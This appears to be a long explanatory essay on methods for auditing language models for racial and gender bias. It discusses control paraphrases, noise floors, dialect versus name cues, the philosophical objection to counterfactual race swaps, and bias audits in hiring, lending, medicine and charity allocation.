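A control edit should change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed its answer to one question in 6% of cases. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed its answer in 14%. A control much heavier than the edit under test would therefore make that edit's effect look too small, and a much lighter one would make it look too large.

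The researchers first calculate the share of tokens that the edit under test changes in each case. They then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original so that the same share changes, to within half a percentage point. The model gets feedback on each attempt and has up to 50 attempts. If none is close enough, the researchers keep the closest one that does not exceed the target. In one 58-token message, swapping the gender changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache.

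A paired, one-sided t-test checks whether the edit moves the answer probabilities more than the matched paraphrase does, on average across messages. If the edit moves them by 0.03 bits for one message and the paraphrase moves them by 0.02, the difference for that message is 0.01. The flip rate is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it needs a bootstrap test instead. The analyst resamples the cases 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both flip rates each time. The p-value is the share of samples in which the edit did not cause more flips than the paraphrase.

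### MedPerturb with a control

In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details affect medical advice. They used a language model to edit health questions from Reddit and summaries of cancer patients in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "kind of", and adding colourful ones such as "wow". Four language models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as a lab test. The models' answers seemed less stable than the students', and the researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more.

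The study measured stability by mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. Its comparison of models with people is doubtful because mutual information is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources. A model that answers "yes" to the same 99 cases out of 100 before and after an edit is perfectly stable but scores only 0.08 bits, while an equally stable person who answers "yes" to half of the cases scores 1 bit.

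Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of the study on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models, adding matched paraphrases for comparison. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. After a Bonferroni correction within each group of 12, 5 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. In the clearest case, colourful language changed the advice about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. Some paraphrases were shorter than the colourful edits, which may have exaggerated this gap slightly.

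None of the 60 gender tests was significant. A length mismatch cannot explain this, because 98% of the paraphrases for the gender edits were within the length tolerance.

### Checking that the test can find an effect

A test that rejects so many effects might be too strict to find any. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth had a p-value just below 0.05.

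The positive control proves little about whether the methods can detect subtle bias, since any reasonable method would detect an 87% flip rate. The researchers also simulated effects of known size. The two divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate and mutual information seldom did better than their false-alarm rates. A study that relies on the flip rate alone can easily miss a real effect.

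A subtler test used occupational biographies. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from biographies found online. The classifiers recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other, and the differences followed the gender imbalance in each occupation. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from this dataset, with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and had two Qwen3 models decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse.

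Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But in the larger model, gender swaps flipped the prediction only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The log-odds were typically 15 or more from zero, so a shift of 0.5 usually made no practical difference. It could matter in a close call, where it would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. A clinic that found such an effect would need to know how many of its messages are close calls.

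### DiscrimEval and the question of direction

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) designed DiscrimEval to look for discrimination in decisions that people might hand to a language model. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* describes templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, in which "yes" is always good for the person. The researchers filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. The discrimination score is the log-odds of "yes" for a given group minus the log-odds for a white 60-year-old man. If his probability of "yes" is 50%, a score of +1 means the group's is 73%.

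The researchers tested Claude 2.0, which favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The pattern persisted when they rewrote the prompts as bulleted lists, in emotional language or with typing errors, although its size varied.

Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark on two Llama 3.1 models and found similar raw effects. On the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. When they compared 14 contrasts of gender, race and age with matched paraphrases, none was significant on either model after correction.

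This result is weaker evidence against discrimination than it seems, because the tests measured only the size of each change, not its direction. Suppose stating that a person is Black raises the log-odds by 1 in every decision, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half of the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half. A test based on size finds no difference, even though the paraphrase's effects average out to zero and the racial label gives a consistent advantage. A fairer test would compare the average signed shifts, as the regression on biographies did. The pattern also persisted across rewritten prompts in the original study, which is a reason to doubt that wording alone explains it, at least for Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the original finding, since they tested a different model.

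### The noise floor

A language model can give different answers to the same input, because it normally picks its words partly at random. The noise floor is how often this happens. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for AI agents that work through a medical case step by step, from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged, then compared every pair of runs on six decisions.

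The main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no stated criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an auditor swapped the patient's race and the main model's decision about controlled drugs flipped 15% of the time, that would be no more than its ordinary variation.

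Setting the temperature to zero, which stops a model from choosing words at random, removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. The fourth model's answers still differed in 2.7% of comparisons, as did 2.3% for a model they used through a commercial service. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise. An auditor should measure the noise floor with the deployed system's settings, because the floor depends on them.

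A flip rate close to the floor does not mean that the edit had no effect. If a model chooses "urgent" with probability *p*, two runs on the same message disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that if an edit changes that probability by δ, then

expected flip rate = average of the two versions' noise floors + δ².

Suppose the clinic's software marks a message urgent on 10% of runs when it is signed with one name and on 20% when it is signed with another. The noise floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the expected flip rate between the two names is 26%. The second name doubles the patient's chance of an urgent label, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average noise floor.

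Comparing the flip rate with only the original version's floor can be worse. If the name raised the chance of an urgent label from 80% to 90%, the expected flip rate would again be 26%, but the original version's floor would be 32%, so a real effect would look smaller than noise.

Counting the direction of the flips avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose 50 of the clinic's pairs flip. If the name has no effect, about half should flip towards "urgent" and half away from it. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then have a probability of less than 1%. This is McNemar's test, and it needs only one run of each version across many messages. It can miss an effect that raises the urgency of some messages and lowers that of others.

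### Why exceeding the noise floor is not enough

Running the same message again shows how often a model's answer changes by chance, but not how often it would change after any rewording. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 changed its assessment in 5.41% of counterfactual pairs, against a baseline of 1.33%, and concludes that models respond systematically to the edits. The comparison supports that conclusion, but the result would be the same for a model that responded just as systematically when a word was replaced with a harmless synonym.

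Yang and colleagues applied both controls to the MedPerturb edits. They ran each prompt ten times and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than rerunning did. These included gender swaps on two of the three questions for the larger model. Only 2 of the 14 also exceeded the matched paraphrases on any measure. The other 12 may not all be effects of wording, because the paraphrase test uses different statistics and is more demanding. They do not estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from wording and how much from the differences between the tests.

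Control edits also change how results for newer models should be interpreted. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on decisions in ten fields such as lending and healthcare. Control edits that changed only punctuation or replaced one word with a synonym flipped about 5% of the answers. Changing a person's name or stated group flipped fewer, 2.2% on average and no more than 5% in any field. In finance, changing the credentials of the source of the advice, for example from a leading bank's analyst to an amateur blogger, flipped 22.6%.

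Basu and Chakraborty take the low demographic figures as a sign that safeguards against such bias broadly work. The figures are consistent with that interpretation but do not establish it, because flip rates can easily miss small directional effects. A single baseline of 5% is also too lenient for the most consistent models. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only 1.3% of all test pairs, so a demographic flip rate of 4% would have been a clear warning for that model, despite being below the baseline. Its actual demographic flip rate was zero, though on only about 100 pairs.

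### What a null result leaves open

The paraphrase comparison assumes that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, told language models to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles while preserving every fact. Two other models then checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones (kappa 0.16). In medicine, even a small rewording can make a symptom sound more serious. If some paraphrases change the correct answer, the control flip rate is too high, and a real effect of gender or race becomes harder to detect.

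The samples were also small. The MedPerturb tests used 100 cases and the DiscrimEval tests 70 decisions, whereas the effect in the biographies was found using thousands of texts. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess of flips was no longer significant for the smaller Qwen3 model, although the effect was still clear in the regression.

Calculating a divergence requires the model's answer probabilities, which companies often do not release. Tamkin and colleagues could use them because they worked for Claude's developer, but an outsider usually has to estimate them from repeated runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85% on a single message, the clinic would need about 140 runs of each version. It could use far fewer runs per message if it wanted only the average effect across many messages.

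A non-significant result means that the test did not detect a difference, but one may still exist. To show that an effect is negligible, an auditor must choose a margin too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Young and Matthews (2026) could do this for pain ratings in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, but in one of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

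### Whether instability is itself a harm

When a harmless phrase sends a patient's urgent message to the wrong queue, the patient is harmed even if the error is equally likely for every group. Priest measured this kind of harm separately from group differences. Three AI systems decided whether each of 1,000 complaints, written in different styles, deserved money, another remedy or nothing. Styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier writers received slightly more generous outcomes, but no group difference in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. For GPT-5-mini, 23% of complaints received money in some styles but not in others.

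Changed facts do not seem to explain most of the disagreement. When Priest removed the rewrites that either checker had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between education groups by 94%, but the decisions remained about as sensitive to wording as before.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in résumé summaries, which varied with the applicant's name without consistently favouring any group, and they warn that ordinary fairness audits may miss it. Priest cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrary decisions matter morally in themselves when one system makes them on a large scale. Someone turned away by one capricious official can try another, but someone whose phrasing triggers a refusal may be refused wherever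 that system is used. This argument applies more to sensitivity to wording than to random variation, because a person who resubmits the same text to a system that varies randomly may get a different result.

People may be no more consistent than an unstable AI system. The medical students in the MedPerturb study agreed with one another only modestly, and no more than the language models did, so the advice a patient received would also have depended on which student read the case.

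Auditors should report instability and discrimination separately, partly because the paraphrase comparison favours erratic models. On the MedQA questions, the smaller model changed its diagnosis after 14.1% of paraphrases and showed no significant gender effect. The larger model was less than half as sensitive to paraphrasing, but its gender effect was significant. Publishing only the comparison would make the less reliable model look fairer. A clinic also should not rely on software that changes its answer after one in seven harmless rewordings, even if it treats men and women alike.

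## How the choice of cue changes the finding

A patient's message has no field for race or gender, so a tester has to signal the patient's group in words. Researchers mostly use four kinds of signal, called cues, and each also carries other information.

| Cue | Example in a message about weight loss | What else it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The patient's name is Tyrone | Social class, age |
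| Explicit label | The patient is a Black man | A hint that race matters to the question |
| Dialect | "I done had" in place of "I have had" | Informality, region |
| Earlier conversation | The patient's previous questions on other subjects | Topic, length, tone |

Some tests put even more information into the cue. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model invent 20 people for each group, with names, backgrounds and preferences, and then make everyday decisions as each of them. In 20 scenarios with a formal and an informal option, such as booking childcare through a website or texting the provider, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. The difference could come from the stated group or from anything in the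 invented life stories. The researchers also regenerated scenarios that showed no difference, so the 506 cases they collected do not show how common such differences are.

### The matched-guise test

The best-known study of dialect as a cue borrowed its method from matched-guise experiments in linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the more controlled version, the same person makes both recordings, so listeners cannot be responding to a different voice.

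*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this for text. It tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. It mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The study also used tweets that were not translations of each other, which are closer to what a model would process in practice but differ in topic as well as dialect. The published results combine both sets, which the researchers found broadly consistent.

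The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says (tweet) tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For the translated pairs, the association of an adjective *x* with the dialect is the average over all pairs of

ln(*P*(*x* | African American English) / *P*(*x* | Standard American English)).

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the dialect makes the adjective more likely.

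The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models about African Americans by name. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives most strongly associated with each cue:

| Model | Explicit label | Dialect |
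|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | Lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | Suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

People in 1933 most often chose "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". The adjectives the models associated with the dialect were, on average, more negative. But the lists rank words by how much the cue raised their probability, so a word can top a list and still be improbable.

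The same method also produced differences in decisions. The models were relatively likely to match writers of African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and relatively unlikely to match them to psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction over acquittal in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. These figures show that dialect can influence a model's choice, but they do not predict how often it would change a real verdict, because no court would decide a case this way.

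Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether any departure from standard spelling or grammar would have the same effect. They used Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, which served much the same purpose as control edits. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text could explain the results. Individual features, such as "ain't" or "finna" (about to), were each enough to evoke the stereotypes.

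The contrast between the two cues suggests that developers had suppressed bias linked to the explicit label but missed bias linked to the dialect. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, had much more favourable associations with the label than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly different. An auditor who used only the label would have concluded that the training had worked.

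### Dialect in newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test three models from 2024. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, nearly all the differences favoured Standard American English, though many were small. The differences generally grew when the models rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference rose by 52%. Testing software that ranks people against one another by showing it one person at a time may therefore underestimate its bias.

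In the side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect made the differences larger for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding about explicit cues, but both results can be true because the explicit labels were different cues. The earlier label named a racial group and came without a tweet, whereas theirs named the dialect of a tweet that the model could also read.

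*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on the same 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For names, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the name. For dialect, they answered questions about 35 short texts, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. Black names raised the share of answers calling a person hireable by 3.1 percentage points on average compared with white names, while African American English lowered it by 30.5 points compared with Standard American English. All 19 models showed both the increase and the decrease.

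An auditor who tested hiring with names alone would report a slight advantage for Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models against discrimination by name because outsiders can check it most easily. The names still had unfavourable effects elsewhere. For instance, 18 of the 19 models were less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined.

The largest dialect effect was a 77-point fall in the share of "yes" answers to whether a text sounded professional. Some of this drop may be a response to informality, because the rewritten texts included spellings such as "gon'" and dropped the final "g" from words ending in "-ing". A third version in casual Standard American English would have helped to separate the effects of dialect and informality. This problem affects the hiring result less, since that question was about the person, but informality may also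 explain part of that effect.

A model can also work less well for speakers of a dialect without judging their character. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave models including GPT-5.5 the same reasoning problems in both dialects and found lower accuracy in African American English in every model family. If the clinic's software gave a message in this dialect a less urgent label, the label alone would not show whether the software had misunderstood the symptoms or taken the patient less seriously.

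### Four cues compared on the same questions

These studies differ in their questions as well as their cues, which makes them hard to compare. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same. The researchers gave 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The imagined users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose right answers did not depend on the user's race or gender.

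They signalled race in all four ways. Names and explicit labels appeared in a short note about the user, with the names taken from three published lists. Earlier conversations came from two collections of chats with Americans whose race and gender were known. For dialect, a language model translated the questions into African American English, and a native speaker checked all 546 components of the translations and corrected 2.

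To compare two cues, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer to each question from its answer without a cue. They then correlated the two sets of shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
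| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Users of the same race, different cues | 0.66 |

The last two rows show that a model's answers depended more on how a prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Answers to dialect differed most from answers to the other cues, so a test with names is a poor guide to how a model will respond to dialect.

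Different lists of Black names produced nearly identical shifts, but this is weak evidence that they signal race equally well. Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so much of the shared shift probably comes from adding a note with any name in it. Correlation also ignores any constant difference between groups. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between Black and white users would still be 1, so the figure of 0.98 does not show equal treatment.

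Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, so a ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. For dialect, they compared African American English with the original question in Standard American English. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced.

| Model and question | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, seeing a doctor | 0.993 | 1.077 |
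| GPT-5.2, legal advice | 0.959 | 1.024 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | 0.999 | 1.018 |
| OLMo 2, legal advice | 0.984 | 1.063 |
| OLMo 2, salary | 0.920 | 1.006 |

The direction of bias in GPT-5.2's legal advice depended on the cue. With one cue, the model was about 4% less likely to tell Black users than white users that their treatment was illegal. With another, it was about 2% more likely to do so on the same legal questions. Two auditors who each used one of these cues would therefore report opposite findings. Both gaps are small in absolute terms. If the model answered "yes" 30% of the time, they would be about 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 27% to 38% depending on the cue.

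Tonneau and colleagues counted such reversals in eight of the nine combinations of model and question. Their criterion was lenient, because the confidence intervals of two cues had to be separate but one of them could still include equality. In two of the eight, including GPT-5.2's salary advice, one end of the range was practically 1.

They also found that 32% of the individual cues led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues for the same model and question. Some of these disagreements were about whether there was a gap at all, which is less serious than disagreeing about its direction. The majority is also not necessarily right, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which gave names the most influence on the majority.

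Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues, none of them dialect, on seven somewhat older models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. These figures don't necessarily contradict the results above, because they correlate the answers themselves rather than the shifts from an answer without a cue. A question that nearly always gets a "yes" will get one with any cue, which raises the correlation.

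Weeber and colleagues' conclusions about groups also depended on the cue. They looked for differences by race, gender or age in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. A name in the model's background instructions produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24, a user's earlier conversations in 9, and an explicit statement by the user in 20. On two tasks, the difference between Black and white users reversed when an explicit label replaced earlier conversations. They suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to tailor its answer, even when the characteristic is irrelevant.

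### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that some cues hardly signal race to the model at all. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or white, or to answer "unknown". These are the shares of Black users whom each model identified as Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99% | 65% | 99% |
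| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Names, depending on the list | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | 0% | Under 1% |

A test with names may therefore find no difference because the model did not connect the names with race. The clinic's tester could check this by asking the software's underlying model the same question. The answer would be only a rough guide, since an association may affect a model's output even if the model does not report it.

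Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to race. The original questions averaged 42 words, but those with an earlier conversation averaged 182 or 288, depending on the collection. Dialect left the length unchanged but slightly lowered the reading level, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Reading level significantly predicted the answers for every model and question, even after the researchers controlled for the race the cue signalled and the race the model guessed. With millions of prompts, even a trivial effect can be significant, but some of these were not trivial. For OLMo 2, each additional grade of reading level went with a recommended salary about $400 higher.

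OLMo 2 recommended salaries 8% lower for questions in African American English, even though it never predicted that the writers were Black. The wording seems to have affected its advice without any detectable prediction about race, and whether this counts as racial bias depends partly on what race is.

### The objection to switching race or sex

In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that anyone who imagines changing a person's race and leaving everything else the same misunderstands what race is. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extended the argument to sex and to causal tests of fairness in AI.

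Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge an assumption called modularity. If a causal diagram has an arrow from sex to occupation, modularity means that an analyst can alter that link while the rest of the diagram, including what it means to be a woman or a man, stays the same. This requires sex to be a trait that exists apart from the social facts it supposedly causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these facts are instead part of what makes sex a social category. Similarly, in chess, moving diagonally is part of what makes a piece a bishop, rather than an effect of being one.

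If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if only a patient's race changed. Suppose the clinic's tester tries to vary only race by writing two messages with the same dialect, neighbourhood and medical history, and signing one "Tyrone" and the other "Todd". On their view, dialect and neighbourhood may be part of what race means in American society, so the tester may have held part of race constant.

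The usual reply is that an audit can change how race is perceived without changing anyone's race. James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers should study the effects of perceived race or sex, because an experiment can change the perception but not the trait. A tester can replace "Todd" with "Tyrone" in a message and see whether the label changes. That experiment has a clear meaning whatever race turns out to be. Tonneau and colleagues similarly argue that apparent effects of race or gender in language models are better understood as responses to particular signals, and that different cues therefore do not measure a single underlying effect.

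If a tester accepts this reply, the experiment is still valid, but it shows only that changing the name from Todd to Tyrone made an urgent label less likely, by a stated amount, in messages of this kind. The tester cannot conclude that the software disadvantages Black patients by that amount, because many Black patients have names that do not signal race and some write in African American English. Estimating the effect on actual patients would require data on which signals appear in their messages and how often. A test that finds no effect of names also does not rule out an effect of dialect.

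On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the tester can use the same experiment as evidence of discrimination, but not as a measurement of the effect of race alone. The tester must also explain why responding to this signal treats people wrongly as members of a group. No experiment can supply that explanation, because it depends on what the signal means in a particular society. A tester who accepts the reply also needs the explanation to call a response to "Tyrone" racial discrimination rather than sensitivity to a word.

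The two views differ most over what to do with the other information in a cue. Someone who wants to isolate the signal of race would try to remove differences in class, formality and reading level, and might attribute part of OLMo 2's lower salaries to sentence structure. Someone persuaded by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that penalising a way of speaking associated with Black Americans can be racial discrimination even if the model never identifies the speaker's race. Testing more prompts would not settle this disagreement, but both sides can use the evidence if the tester reports the result for each cue separately and describes what else the cue changed.

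Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the range across several cues that people actually use. Patients usually sign their messages and write in their own dialect but seldom state their race, so names and dialect are more informative than labels for the clinic. If the two kinds of cue give opposite results, averaging them would hide a disadvantage for patients who write in the dialect.

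## Bias probes in hiring, lending and medicine

Tests that change only a name come from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively African American names, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose the names from birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago did not link with the expected race.

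Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white or African American names to résumés. Résumés with white names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African American names got one for about every 15. A white name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for African American names. Because the assignment was random, the names must have caused the gap, although a name can suggest social class as well as race. They found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it, which counts against class as the explanation.

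This design takes little effort with a language model, since a tester can submit the same application thousands of times. But the employers in Boston and Chicago were making real decisions, whereas most audits of language models ask for a decision about an invented person in a prompt that the tester wrote.

### Hiring audits that disagree

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models, most of them about hiring. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In 2024, Johann Gaebler and colleagues had 11 models rate applicants one at a time and found an advantage for women and ethnic minorities. Alejandro Salinas and colleagues also used single ratings, with six models, some of them among those 11, and found a disadvantage for these groups. According to Young and Matthews, names associated with Black women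 received the worst outcomes across the 42 prompt templates in the Salinas study.

The same model can favour women on one task and men on another. In 2024, Huy Nghiem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to choose among several candidates, and the models chose those with female names more often. When the models set a salary for one candidate at a time, they gave women less on average than equally qualified men. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models choosing between a man and a woman with matched qualifications also chose the woman more often, but rated men and women more equally when scoring one résumé at a time.

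Some of the disagreement reflects the age of the models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on race, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Models from 2024 or later either showed no racial gap or significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. This may explain why audits of GPT-3.5 tended to find penalties for women and minorities, but it does not explain why Gaebler's and Salinas's teams disagreed about some of the same models.

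Test results also depend on how much detail the prompt contains. A simple instruction against bias can remove racial and gender gaps in a bare test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and limits such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet then showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates, despite the instructions against bias. An employer's real prompt would probably contain such details, so a model that passes a bare test may still treat applicants unequally in use.

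Many employers use software to search for suitable candidates before anyone rates them. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that search models could react about as strongly to edits unrelated to race or gender as to demographic ones. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model that matches professional profiles to queries. Changing the name on a profile moved its score by 11% on average, and putting in an invented string of letters moved it by 14%, while changing a number moved it by only 1.5%. The model is therefore sensitive to names, but much of that sensitivity may be unrelated to the race or gender a name suggests.

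### Charity appeals in three formats

Lukk suspected that the format of the question explained much of the disagreement, and tested this with 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The requests imitated common features of 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, and names signalled each claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

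| Group, compared with white claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

Lukk reports that the models favoured all three groups when rating them, but that Asian claimants fell behind white ones in the rankings. This reversal is statistically clear for only one group, and it is small, since a loss of 0.067 places amounts to dropping one place in about one list out of 15.

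How the models divided the money depended on how obvious the comparison was. When a prompt repeated the same appeal under different names, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the gap between white claimants and other groups averaged $36. In disguised prompts, the appeals also described different situations, which Lukk balanced across the names. Equal splits were then rare, and the average gap rose to $121.

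Lukk concludes that tests with identical appeals understate the disparities a model would produce in use. The rise from $36 to $121 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because part of it may be noise. Both figures average the size of each model's gap, whichever group it favours, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Chance has little effect when everyone gets the same amount, but much more once the appeals differ.

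The stated cause of the need had a much larger and more consistent effect than race or gender. Claimants whose need had an external cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had led to the problem. When the cause was something people tend to condemn, such as heavy drinking, claimants who said they were getting treatment or otherwise putting things right received $795 more than those who did not.

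### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they submitted 12 invented files, such as résumés or credit records, each under the 40 names Lukk had used.

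The models answered in three formats. They rated one application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision (whether to shortlist, approve or escalate), or ranked four applications, with ties allowed. In each field and format, Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. They planned all 36 comparisons in advance.

None of the 36 comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The main test was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, relative to white applicants. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). In the yes-or-no format, the models shortlisted about 56% of applications, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

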